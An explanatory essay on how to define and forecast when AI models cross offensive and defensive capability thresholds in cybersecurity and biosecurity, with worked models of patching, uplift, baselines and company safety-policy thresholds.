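# Measuring and forecasting when AI crosses offensive and defensive capability thresholds

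## What offensive and defensive thresholds are

A capability threshold is a stated level of performance at which an artificial intelligence (AI) model starts to change what attackers or defenders can do. AI companies write thresholds into their safety policies mainly to address attackers. For example, a company promises stronger safeguards once a model can break into a well-protected network on its own. But much of the skill that makes a model dangerous also makes it useful for protection, so there is a defensive threshold too. If attackers gain new abilities well before defenders do, the time in between is dangerous, and it helps to know in advance whether such a gap is coming.

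Comparing offensive and defensive capabilities means comparing pairs of tasks, and these overlap more in some fields than in others. In computer security, an attacker wants to exploit a vulnerability, a flaw that can make software do what its owner does not want, and a defender wants to patch it by changing the software to remove the flaw. Both work on the same code. In biology, an attacker might want to enhance a pathogen so that it spreads more easily or makes people sicker, and a health agency wants to detect it once it is spreading. These tasks share very little, since enhancement happens in a laboratory and detection in clinics and reporting systems, so a model could help a lot with one and hardly at all with the other.

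### From flaw to installed patch

Attack and defense both start when someone discovers a vulnerability. Security researchers call it a zero-day as long as the software's maintainers don't know about it. An attacker who has found it needs an exploit, a working method of using the flaw, before they can attack. The maintainers have to write a patch, test that it fixes the flaw without breaking anything else, and release it. The patch then protects a machine only once its owner installs it. Releasing a patch also carries a risk, because an attacker who never found the flaw can study the patch and work out what it fixes.

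Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, estimated how often AI models succeed at each of these steps. Defensive steps came out ahead of offensive ones, attempt for attempt, and yet the defender's longer path ate up the advantage. (The estimates come from a panel of language models playing security experts, so they are a reasoned guess and not a measurement.)

Installing fixes takes much of the time. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use, which organisations should fix first. CyberScoop, a news site, reported that the organisations Verizon studied for its annual breach report fully fixed only 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, describes data that the security company Qualys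 supplied for the same report. Four weeks after CISA listed a vulnerability, 35% of the affected instances were still open, and about 9% had no prospect of closing soon. Organisations closed more instances than in any earlier year, but the number of instances grew faster. AI caused little or none of this, since the data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

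Attackers meanwhile got quicker. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a mean time to exploit of minus seven days in 2025, so exploitation began, on average, a week before a patch existed. In 2018 the mean was 63 days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The mean covers only exploited flaws, so it is weak evidence about the typical flaw, but defenders now often start late on the flaws that matter most.

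### From first infection to response

Public health agencies have a standard target, called 7-1-7, for how quickly to detect and respond to an outbreak. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics*, a study from Cambodia, defines it as detecting a suspected outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, notifying the responsible authority within 1 day of detection, and completing seven early response actions, such as a first investigation, within 7 days of notification.

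*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* reviewed 41 outbreaks in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022. Detection took a median of 6 days and ranged from 0 to 157. Health services met the detection target in 54% of outbreaks, the notification target in 71% and the response target in 49%. Thailand did better on detection, meeting the target in 85% of outbreaks in 2024 and the first half of 2025, according to the tables in *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*. Still, only half of the Thai outbreaks with complete records met all three targets.

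These times depend on when the clock starts. *Evaluation of response to a cholera outbreak in January 2024*, a case study from Uganda, defines the date of emergence for a disease that is not normally present as the day the first linked patient felt symptoms. For a disease that is always present, it is the day cases rose by a preset amount above their usual level. A claim that an AI system detects outbreaks "five days earlier" is therefore incomplete without the starting date and the existing system used for comparison. Such a gain, usually called detection lead time, shortens only the first stage. An alarm that comes five days early helps less if the laboratory confirmation and the response team take as long as before.

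### Capability, uplift and effect

Claims about AI and security tend to run together three different quantities.

- **Capability** is what a model does in a test, such as the share of known flaws for which it produces a working exploit.
- **Uplift** is the change in what a given actor can achieve with AI, compared with the same actor using the best tools available without it.
- **Effect** is what changes outside the test: how many break-ins succeed, how many machines are safe, how many people fall ill.

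Evidence on capability, uplift and effects can look very different at the same moment. On capability, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that found 77% of the vulnerabilities planted by the organisers of a US government competition, and a model, OpenAI's o3, that beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. On uplift in biology, Bengio, Clare and colleagues found mixed results, with early studies showing little or no benefit to people who had AI and a later one showing a substantial benefit. They could not tell whether AI had made cyberattacks more frequent or more severe overall, since a rising count of attacks may only mean that defenders notice more of them. Kutscher, writing for the incident-response firm Mandiant, likewise did not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches were the direct result of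 AI. Both judgements came before the much stronger models of spring 2026, so they are a poor guide to the present, but they show that AI can score highly on tests without a clear effect on breaches.

An AI system can score high on a test without producing uplift, for example because the user could already do the task with existing tools or because the test left out the step where people get stuck. Uplift can also be negative, if people do worse with AI than without it. This is one reason why *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a set of guidelines from 2026, avoids "uplift" as a main label. The word suggests an improvement before anyone has measured one.

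The step from uplift to effect adds further unknowns. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack as

$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts in a year, $P$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds and $h$ is the harm from each success. A trial that gives people a task, some with AI and some without, measures a change in something like $P$. It can't tell us how many more people will try. And $P$ in the real world depends on what defenders have done in the meantime, quite possibly with the same model.

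Benchmark tests take little effort and trials with people can take months, so it is strongly tempting to substitute tests for trials. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a 2026 framework, proposes doing this openly, by fitting a regression that predicts uplift from benchmark scores and applying it to each new model. It would reserve human trials for spot checks and for cases where the predicted uplift crosses a preset threshold. That seems sensible as long as the relation between scores and uplift in older models still holds in newer ones, which only more trials can confirm.

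A threshold can be set at any of the three levels, and companies choose different ones. Anterola and colleagues class the "High" cyber threshold in OpenAI's 2025 policy as capability-based because it depends on what the model can do, such as automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether uplift adds expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. A model can therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company policies, criticises thresholds based on "material uplift" for not stating how much uplift is material.

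A threshold can also be defined at one level and tested at another. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) defines a "Limited" cyber rating as no material shift in the offence–defence balance, which is how much attackers must spend to succeed compared with what defenders must spend to stop them. The developers' evidence is a set of hacking exercises in which the model attacks. Such exercises can show that a model is a weak attacker, but not which way the balance moves, because that also depends on what the model does for defenders.

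### Why one score cannot say who gains

A single "cyber capability" score doesn't show whether a model has improved at offence or defence. If the score rises from 40 to 60, the model may have improved at writing exploits, at writing patches, or at finding flaws, which helps both sides. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that offence and defence need not share a scale, and that the outcome depends on how the two kinds of performance interact.

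The parts of offense and defense seem to advance at different speeds. Anterola and colleagues cite an outside analysis that put Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits but found a less clear lead in discovering vulnerabilities. On the defensive side, writers at Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, judged that frontier AI helps much more with discovering vulnerabilities than with developing patches. Aspen Digital's *beyond model restrictions*, a review of the months after the Mythos announcement, similarly concludes that discovery sped up but repair did not. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) predicts that the unevenness will last for a while, since AI can speed up an attacker's work more easily than monitoring, coordination between teams and patch installation.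 It also notes that the field has no widely accepted framework for measuring any of this.

A "biology capability" score is an even worse guide. A test of virology knowledge may cover material that helps both vaccine developers and attackers, but its results are almost no help in predicting whether a health agency will notice an outbreak sooner, because that depends on who reports what and how fast.

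Separate scores for attack and defence are better, provided that each comes with its definition of success. *Certifying Ghosts*, a 2026 paper on EU security law, cites 23 contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computer systems. The defenders patched 54.3% of the vulnerabilities, while the attackers gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. When the researchers rescored the same contests and counted a defence as successful only if it kept the service running and prevented every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

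### What "crossed first" means

To say that offence or defence "crossed first" is to compare two dates. For each side, let $T$ be the earliest date on which a named actor can complete a named task, with at least a stated rate of success and at no more than a stated cost. Offence crossed first if

$$T_{\text{offence}} < T_{\text{defence}}$$

and defence crossed first if the inequality runs the other way. A change in any of the named items can change the answer.

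**The task** has to include its criterion for success, as the contests above show, and the stage it covers. "Write a patch that passes the maintainers' tests" and "protect 90% of the machines that run the program" are different defensive tasks with different crossing dates. In biology, the offensive and defensive tasks differ so much that a claim has to state both in full. The defensive task might be "raise a correct alarm a week earlier than the present system".

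**The actor** is the person or organisation whose performance we are asking about, whether a novice, an expert, a state or a small firm.

**The success rate** must be measured over enough trials. Anterola and colleagues give an example in which a model completes a simulated network attack in 2 runs out of 10. The observed rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. With only ten runs each for attack and defence, a difference of a few months between their crossing dates may be noise. Anterola and colleagues propose triggering safeguards when the lower end of that range exceeds zero. This is meant to prevent a single lucky run from triggering them, but with their method one success is enough to put the lower end above zero. A higher threshold, such as 50%, is harder to cross by luck and easier to compare between attack and defence.

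**The compute budget** matters because models do better when they can compute for longer. On the same simulated attack, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails at the smaller budget may pass at the larger one, so the date of crossing a threshold depends on the budget.

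**The date** has to be when the specified actor can use the capability, since a company may demonstrate a skill in its own laboratory long before a criminal group can use it. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the gap between the most advanced models and the widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", time in which society can prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, counts early access as a head start only if the chosen defenders finish deploying their protection before attackers obtain a comparable model and before the public release.

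### A hypothetical timeline

Suppose two tests use the same hundred known flaws. A model crosses the defensive threshold when it writes correct patches for half of them at no more than $100 each, and the offensive threshold when it writes working exploits for half of them within the same price limit. The events below are invented, but the installation time is the 63 days that Landolt and colleagues took from industry data for the software sector, with machines updating at an even pace.

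| Date | Event | Machines protected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | A model crosses the defensive threshold | 0% |
| 1 February | After a month of checks, the maintainers of a popular program start using the model and find a serious new flaw | 0% |
| 1 March | The maintainers ship a tested patch; on the same day a newer model, open to everyone, crosses the offensive threshold | 0% |
| 15 March | A criminal group using the newer model has a working exploit for the flaw | 22% |
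| 27 April | Installation continues | 90% |
| 3 May | The last machine installs the patch | 100% |

Defence crossed its test threshold two months before offence did. Thresholds can also be defined by effect, so that defence crosses when 90% of the machines are safe and offence crosses when the group can break into most of them. By this measure offence crosses first, on 15 March, when 78% of the machines are still vulnerable, and defence crosses six weeks later. If installation took two weeks instead of nine, every machine would have the patch by 15 March, and defence would cross first on both measures even though the two models and their scores were the same.

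## What theory predicts when both sides improve

In the invented timeline, attackers and defenders crossed their test thresholds two months apart. Real gaps may often be that short, since both sides end up using much the same AI models. One might guess that little changes when both sides improve together, because neither has gained on the other.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that this guess is wrong in at least two cases, ground invasions and the search for software flaws. In both, equal growth in effort first helped the attacker and later the defender.

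### Gaps first, then saturation

Their simplest example is a border wall. A wall along half the border does little, because the attacker can go around it, so doubling its length much more than doubles its value. In 1940, France's Maginot Line covered only part of its eastern border, and Germany invaded where it was missing. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have defended itself notably better if both countries had spent twice as much.

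In software, flaws take the place of gaps in the wall. Let $N$ be the number of flaws in a system, and let $A$ and $D$ be the effort that attackers and defenders put into searching, measured so that one unit finds one flaw on average. The number of zero-days that attackers can expect to hold is

$$E[S] = \min(N, A) \times \frac{N - \min(N, D)}{N}$$

The first factor is the number of flaws attackers find, and the second is the fraction of those flaws that defenders have missed. When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so attackers can use nearly all of the ones they find. Defenders already know about most of the flaws attackers find when both sides search a lot.

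The formula also gives the offence–defence balance as a ratio of spending. Suppose there are 100 flaws and an attacker wants to expect one zero-day. If the defender spends 10 units, the attacker needs about 1.1, or a ninth as much. If the defender spends 50, the attacker needs only 2, or a twenty-fifth as much. If the defender spends 90, the attacker needs 10, which is a ninth again. Past the halfway point, the attacker has to spend a growing share of what the defender spends, but the two amounts become roughly equal only when the defender finds 99 of the 100 flaws.

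All this assumes that the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, that nobody adds new flaws, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the basic pattern holds under reasonable changes to these assumptions, such as some correlation or diminishing returns to searching.

They also name four conditions that together guarantee the pattern in any kind of conflict:

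- Full defensive coverage of a point makes attack there nearly useless. (A flaw that both sides know about is no longer a zero-day.)
- With enough effort, defenders can cover every point.
- With less effort, they leave gaps that attackers can use.
- The attack as a whole succeeds if it succeeds at one point, and fails if it fails at all of them.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose a warship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. Then 4% of the missiles get through, so the ship takes 4 hits from 100 missiles and 40 from 1,000. More missiles on both sides always means more hits on the ship, unless the defender can fill the sky with interceptors, which would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for future work, so we can infer little about biology from their result for software.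 It isn't even clear what full coverage would be in biology.

They apply the formula to AI by treating a better search tool as extra effort on both sides. Automated discovery of flaws should then help attackers at first and defenders in the long run. But they call the short-term effect ambiguous, because good tools might lead both sides to the same flaws.

### When defenders fix only part of what they find

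The formula counts a flaw as harmless once defenders have found it. In practice someone has to fix it, and a small change to the model brings this in. Let attackers find each of the $N$ flaws with probability $a$ and defenders with probability $d$, independently of each other, and let defenders fix a share $p$ of the flaws they find on the machines in question. Attackers then hold

$$N \cdot a \cdot (1 - d \cdot p)$$

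usable flaws. The table shows this number for $N = 100$ when both sides are equally good at searching, so that $a = d = x$. In the last column, defenders can fix at most 30 flaws, however many they find.

| Chance that each side finds a flaw ($x$) | All finds fixed ($p = 1$) | 80% fixed ($p = 0.8$) | Half fixed ($p = 0.5$) | At most 30 fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.2 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 30 | 37.5 | 35 |
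| 0.9 | 9 | 25.2 | 49.5 | 63 |

If defenders fix everything they find, the number rises and then falls as both sides get better at searching, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's result. If they fix only half, it never falls. The peak is at $x = 1/(2p)$, where $p$ is the fraction they fix, and it reaches 1 when $p$ is one half. Better searching on both sides can therefore help defenders only if they fix more than half of what they find.

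It's hard to say whether the real $p$ is above or below one half. The patching figures given earlier fall on both sides, depending on whether one counts flaws or affected instances and how long one waits.

There is also reason to expect $p$ to fall as $d$ rises, because AI can find flaws faster than people can deal with them. *When AI leaves the lab*, an account of a UK government pilot, warns that prioritising flaws, reviewing them and generating patches must not overwhelm the human processes around them. The last column of the table shows a crude version of this problem, with a limit of 30 fixes. Better searching on both sides then leaves attackers with seven times as many usable flaws as before.

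$N$ won't stay at 100 either. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, point out that new features, vendors' updates and even security fixes can all introduce flaws. If AI helps developers write three times as much code with the same density of flaws, $N$ becomes 300. At $x = 0.9$, attackers then hold 27 flaws even when defenders fix everything they find, compared with 25 at the peak of the original curve.

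The order in which the two sides improve matters more than any of this. With $p = 1$, if defenders reach 0.9 while attackers are still at 0.1, attackers hold one usable flaw. If attackers reach 0.9 while defenders are still at 0.1, they hold 81. Garfinkel and Dafoe's general framework can't represent a head start because it treats a conflict as one round in which both sides commit all their resources at once. They suspect that adding rounds would not usually change the pattern, but they had not explored this in depth.

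### When both sides use the same model

If attackers and defenders run the same AI model on the same code, they may well find the same flaws. If the overlap is complete, defenders know every flaw that attackers know, and attackers hold $N \cdot x \cdot (1 - p)$ usable flaws. With $p = 1$ this is zero at every level of skill. With $p = 0.5$ it is 5, 25 and 45 at the three levels in the table, compared with 9.5, 37.5 and 49.5 without overlap. Overlap helps defenders at every level, but unless they fix everything, the number of usable flaws still rises with skill. How well defenders search no longer matters separately, and the outcome depends on how much they fix.

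The size of the overlap in practice is an open question, though it seems to be small for human researchers. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite security researcher Eric Rescorla's argument that attackers rarely rediscover what defenders find, and they report that the most sophisticated study at the time supported this without settling it. A shared AI model should raise the overlap, though probably not to 100%, because two users of one model give it different instructions and computing budgets. Overlap from a shared model also makes it harder to estimate $N$, and so to tell how far along the curve the two sides are. If two independent searches each find 50 flaws and have 25 in common, we can estimate that $N$ is about 100. If the searches share a model, the same result could come from a much larger $N$.

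Attackers would also look for other ways in. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, predicts that if both sides have comparable discovery tools, the advantage will move to areas where human involvement still helps, such as niche skills, insider threats and operations involving physical equipment.

### Eighteen asymmetries

Cyber conflict involves more than searching for flaws. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected the main arguments from the literature about which side has the advantage, nine for offense and nine for defense, and considered how AI might change each.

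| Arguments for a defensive advantage | Arguments for an offensive advantage |
|---|---|
| Defenders shape the digital terrain | Attackers need only one success |
| Defence can be resilient | Attackers pick their victims |
| Defenders can watch their own networks | Attackers pick the moment |
| Defenders can supply local resources | Attackers set their own goals |
| Attackers must get through all the defences | Targets are easy to find |
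| Defenders outnumber attackers | Defence has to be reliable |
| Attacks take time | Defence involves more bureaucracy |
| Offence risks escalation | Defence has systematic vulnerabilities |
| Attackers lack legitimacy | Defence has systemic vulnerabilities |

"Attackers must get through all the defences" and "attackers need only one success" can both be true, because each target has several layers of defence and there are many targets. Suppose an attack takes five steps and an AI agent completes each with a probability of 50%. It gets through all five about 3% of the time. If the agent improves to 90% per step, it gets through 59% of the time, so layered defences lose much of their value as agents become reliable. Even at 50% per step, the agent will probably breach at least one target if it can try a hundred separate ones.

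Other entries affect the variables in the formula above. Bureaucracy and the need for reliability hold down $p$, the share of flaws that defenders fix. Control over the terrain lets defenders reduce $N$, for instance by removing software they don't need.

Lohn concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer on whether AI will favour offence or defence, and calls the individual assessments preliminary. There are nine arguments for each side, but nobody knows how much weight each deserves, so the equal count does not show that the two sides are balanced. Even published estimates of what offensive operations cost, which Lohn had compiled for an earlier study, differ by a factor of a million. Lohn thinks asking which way AI moves the balance is more useful than asking where it stands, since defenders will want to move it in their favour whichever side is ahead.

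### Clear and unclear success

In September 2026 Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued that AI currently favours attackers because attackers and defenders have to solve different kinds of problems. His NCSC post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political.

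Martin (2026) argues in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that automated tools are better suited to attack than to defensive work. An attacker soon learns whether the exploit ran or the malware reported back from inside the network, so a tool can try something, check the result and try again. Defensive work often has no clear point at which it has succeeded. It also takes place on live systems, where a patch can take down the company's remote access and a new firewall rule can stop part of the business from working, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

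Repetition can favor the attacker, who can run a mediocre agent many times and keep the successes, while the defender bears the consequences of every failure. An attacking agent that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts, and can tell when it has succeeded, has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A defensive agent that makes 100 changes to live systems, each with an independent 1% chance of causing an outage, has a 63% chance of causing at least one.

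Much of what slows defenders down has nothing to do with AI. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, cites examples from Chismon's post, such as getting the budget to replace an old server or persuading whoever runs a system to agree on a time to patch it. Ellis (2026), in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, similarly notes that an attacker's model doesn't need approval from a change advisory board, the committee that signs off changes to a company's systems.

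Chismon's argument is strongest for changes to live systems and weaker for finding and repairing flaws in code. A defender who tests an exploit on a copy of the program gets the same clear signal as an attacker. After a repair, the defender can check that the exploit now fails and that the program still passes its tests, and a mistake breaks only the copy. Attackers also get unclear signals, because they can see that an exploit ran but can't always tell whether someone has noticed them.

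### What defenders own

The usual reply to arguments like Chismon's is that defenders own their systems and can watch and change them, while attackers have to work with whatever they find.

Defenders own the code, so they can search it for flaws before attackers do. Murphy and Stone give the example of Google, which used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and had it patched before the faulty version was released. No user had to install anything, so $p$ in the formula was 1. If developers did this for all new code, attackers could exploit only older software and flaws that the defenders' tools miss.

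Fixes also last, whereas an attacker's discovery loses its value once someone else finds and repairs the flaw. In a comment on the *International AI Safety Report*, the security consultancy NCC Group argued that better automated discovery helps both sides, but defenders fix and report the flaws they find, which leaves fewer to attack.

Defenders who can observe their networks don't need to prevent every break-in, because they can catch an intruder partway through the attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the NCSC recommend using AI to harden systems and improve threat detection, among other uses, in AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*.

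Chismon accepts part of this reply. The post advises organisations to start with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts, and to judge any further automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The NCSC is itself building AI agents for detection, analysis and response, in a programme described in *Cyber Shield* (2026). But according to Martin, Chismon thinks that making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy is still an unsolved problem. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how soon defenders can let AI act on live systems, and how much they can achieve before then by working on copies and on unreleased code.

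### Organisations that adopt defences late

Owning a system helps defenders only if they use that advantage. Murphy and Stone argue that theories of the offence–defence balance assume defenders who take cyber risk seriously and can respond to it in time. They call such defenders "leading-edge organisations" and have large technology companies in mind. They consider most companies "trailing-edge organisations", with old software, few security staff and slow patching. They cite a 2025 UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

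This neglect can be rational. There are many more vulnerable companies than people able to attack them, so a dull target with poor defences may never have been worth anyone's time. Murphy and Stone expect AI to end this protection by making each attack cheaper. Suppose a break-in at a small firm is worth $20,000 to a criminal and one attempt in fifty succeeds, so an attempt is worth $400 on average. That is too little to justify several days of an expert's time, but if an AI agent can make an attempt for $20, every firm of this kind is worth attacking.

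*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding et al., 2026) extends the argument to rarely used software. Developing an exploit costs about the same whether a program has a thousand users or a hundred million, so attackers have concentrated on popular programs. Cheaper exploit development makes niche programs worth attacking too. Agents can also tailor an attack to each victim, for example by searching stolen documents for the most valuable material. This used to take too much labour for all but the best targets.

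A company that doesn't respond never reaches the later phase in which defenders gain. Suppose its defenders keep finding 10% of the flaws and fixing half of those, while attackers go from finding 10% to finding 90%. The share of flaws that attackers can use rises from 9.5% to 85.5%. Murphy and Stone add that catching up with today's best defenders would not be enough, because attackers will develop exploits sooner than they do now. They also expect most of these companies to invest only after an attack has done substantial damage.

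Not every small company is in this position. Murphy and Stone acknowledge that users of Apple devices or Google's hosting benefit from those companies' security spending, and a firm that relies entirely on such services gets many of its fixes without doing anything. The exposed firms are those with their own software and old equipment, and they include important ones. Michael Adjei of the security vendor Illumio told SecurityWeek that legacy infrastructure and patching timelines still constrain most of the organisations that underpin national resilience. In November 2026 the NCSC warned in *Cyber chief* that "tech on the cheap" had left UK organisations exposed.

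The surge in attacks that Murphy and Stone predicted for the near future had not shown up by late September 2026. Martin reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Attackers may be slow to adopt the new tools, or small firms may not notice or report attacks.

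## Who is being compared when uplift is measured

The same AI model can help an amateur hacker and a state intelligence agency by very different amounts, as it can a large software company and a small firm with old equipment. A figure for uplift therefore means little without a reference actor, whose performance we compare with and without AI, and a baseline, which is whatever that actor would have used instead.

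### Difference and ratio

Let $p_0$ be the probability that the actor succeeds at a task without AI, and $p_1$ the probability with AI. The two usual measures of uplift are the difference and the ratio:

$$p_1 - p_0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

They can rank actors in opposite orders, as in this invented case.

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People who try | 10,000 | 100 |
| Success without AI | 2% | 60% |
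| Success with AI | 10% | 70% |
| Difference | 8 points | 10 points |
| Ratio | 5 | 1.17 |
| Extra successes | 800 | 10 |

Experts gain more than novices when uplift is measured as the difference between success rates with and without AI, but novices gain far more when it is measured as the ratio. The number of extra successes is the difference multiplied by the number of people who try, so neither measure alone gives it.

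Even the number of added successes can mislead, because some successes do much more harm than others. If AI adds 800 successes by novices, each costing the victims $50,000, and 10 by experts, each costing $10 million, it adds $40 million of harm through novices and $100 million through experts. With these counts, experts add more harm whenever one of their successes is over 80 times as harmful as a novice's, which is plausible if novices steal from individuals while experts shut down companies.

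The ratio can't exceed 1.67 for someone who already succeeds 60% of the time without AI, so skilled actors always seem to gain little. The ratio is also unstable when few people succeed without AI, which is especially a problem in trials with novices. If 1 person in 50 succeeds without AI and 5 in 50 succeed with it, the ratio is 5. One more lucky success in the group without AI would cut the ratio to 2.5, while the difference would only fall from 8 percentage points to 6.

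### What the actor would use instead

Suppose a novice succeeds 10% of the time with a company's new model (this number is again invented). The uplift depends heavily on what we compare this with.

| Baseline | Success at baseline | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools at all | 0.5% | 9.5 points | 20 |
| Internet search | 2% | 8 points | 5 |
| A free open-weight model | 6% | 4 points | 1.67 |
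| Last year's best model | 8% | 2 points | 1.25 |

Hardly anyone works without tools, so the first row overstates the AI's uplift. The comparison with internet search shows what AI as a technology has added. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, is a sensible baseline for a company deciding whether to release a stronger model, because people would still have the open-weight model if the company withheld the new one. But this assumes the actor can get the open-weight model to work, and a novice may not be able to.

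Last year's model is the riskiest baseline for a safety threshold. If each year's model adds 2 points over the previous year's and the threshold is a 5-point gain, no model ever crosses it, even though five years of releases add 10 points in total.

The large AI companies avoid this in their thresholds by fixing the baseline in the past. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares against a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021 but not the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines its threshold for novel biological weapons relative to a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a baseline without generative AI. But fixed baselines are hard to reproduce in an experiment, because nobody can give a control group in 2026 the internet of 2021, and even an ordinary web search now returns answers written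 by AI.

A moving baseline can return when a company decides whether to release a model that has crossed a threshold. Google may then consider what other public models can do and how well their safeguards work, on the grounds that a release adds little risk if a similar model with few safeguards is already available. Anthropic also allows such arguments, but if one plays a major role in a risk report, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report. The reasoning is sound for any single release, but if every company uses it to release models slightly more capable than its rivals', the added risk looks small each time while the total keeps growing.

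### The actors in companies' thresholds

The three companies name different actors, and mostly only for biology.

| Company | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "novice" actors (High threshold); "an expert" (Critical threshold) | No actor named |
| Anthropic | People with "basic technical backgrounds"; "a well-resourced team" | No cyber threshold in this policy |
| Google | "low to medium resourced actors" | No actor named |

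OpenAI's wording comes from its April 2025 framework. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was replacing the framework because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. Two weeks later, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company was still applying the framework's thresholds and classed its Astra model as the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

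OpenAI's policy uses "novice" to mean anyone with a basic technical background relevant to the task, and Anthropic's gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of such a background. A trial that recruits people with no science education could therefore find little uplift from a model that helps these novices a great deal.

Google sorts actors by resources instead of skill. A biologist with no money and a wealthy group with no scientist are both limited, but a model that supplies expert knowledge helps the group much more.

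At the upper end, OpenAI and Anthropic focus on nearly opposite kinds of uplift. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of biological threat. It also covers a model that can carry out the whole process through connected equipment, with no human intervention. Anthropic is concerned with a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, but lacks one of the few hundred specialists whom the work would normally require. Replacing those specialists is a different ability from telling them something new or making them much more productive, so a model could do one without the other.

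OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber describes a model that finds and exploits zero-days in many well-protected critical systems "without human intervention", or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a high-level goal. This threshold concerns the model's own capability, so there is no actor whose uplift could be measured. Google's cyber threshold depends on uplift but doesn't specify who receives it. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, written to meet a Californian law. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three companies belong, recommends that companies' threat scenarios specify the threat actor and the bottlenecks where AI could help.

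Uplift still depends on the actor when a model can attack alone. If the model completes an attack half the time regardless of who starts it, $p_1$ is 50% for everyone with access, but $p_0$ still differs. An amateur who could not complete the attack before gains 50 percentage points, while an expert who already succeeded 60% of the time gains nothing on that task, except perhaps time to attempt more attacks. The people who were least able before then gain the most, so it becomes more important to know how many of them there are and what they want.

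None of the three policies sets a matching defensive threshold. OpenAI comes closest, because it defines its cyber category to cover both offence and defence and is concerned that a High model may upset the balance between them. But it includes improved defence only among its recommended responses, as something to "contribute towards", and sets no level that defenders should reach. Google recommends only moderate security for the parameters of a model that crosses its cyber threshold, partly because automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage from a theft. That may be right, but its framework has no test of whether those defences exist yet.

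The omission is understandable, since the thresholds exist to trigger safeguards, which a purely defensive skill doesn't need. A defensive threshold would still be easy to write in the same style, such as "The model enables a national health agency to detect outbreaks of known diseases a week earlier than with the tools available in 2021."

### Defenders as reference actors

The same formulas work for defenders, but small differences can matter more. If a company blocks 98% of attempted break-ins without AI and 99% with it, the difference is one percentage point and the ratio is 1.01, but successful break-ins have halved. For defenders who already do well, the change in failures is usually the better measure.

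A large software firm has security engineers, automated testing tools and its own source code, so its baseline is high and AI has to find flaws that the existing tools miss. But one success can protect every customer. Suppose 1,000 hospitals are about to receive a program with one serious flaw. If AI raises the firm's chance of finding the flaw before release from 60% to 70%, it protects 100 more hospitals on average, although in any one case the firm protects either all 1,000 or none. If the flaw is released, raising the share of hospitals that install the patch in time from 20% to 30% would protect 100 more hospitals too, and AI could help with that.

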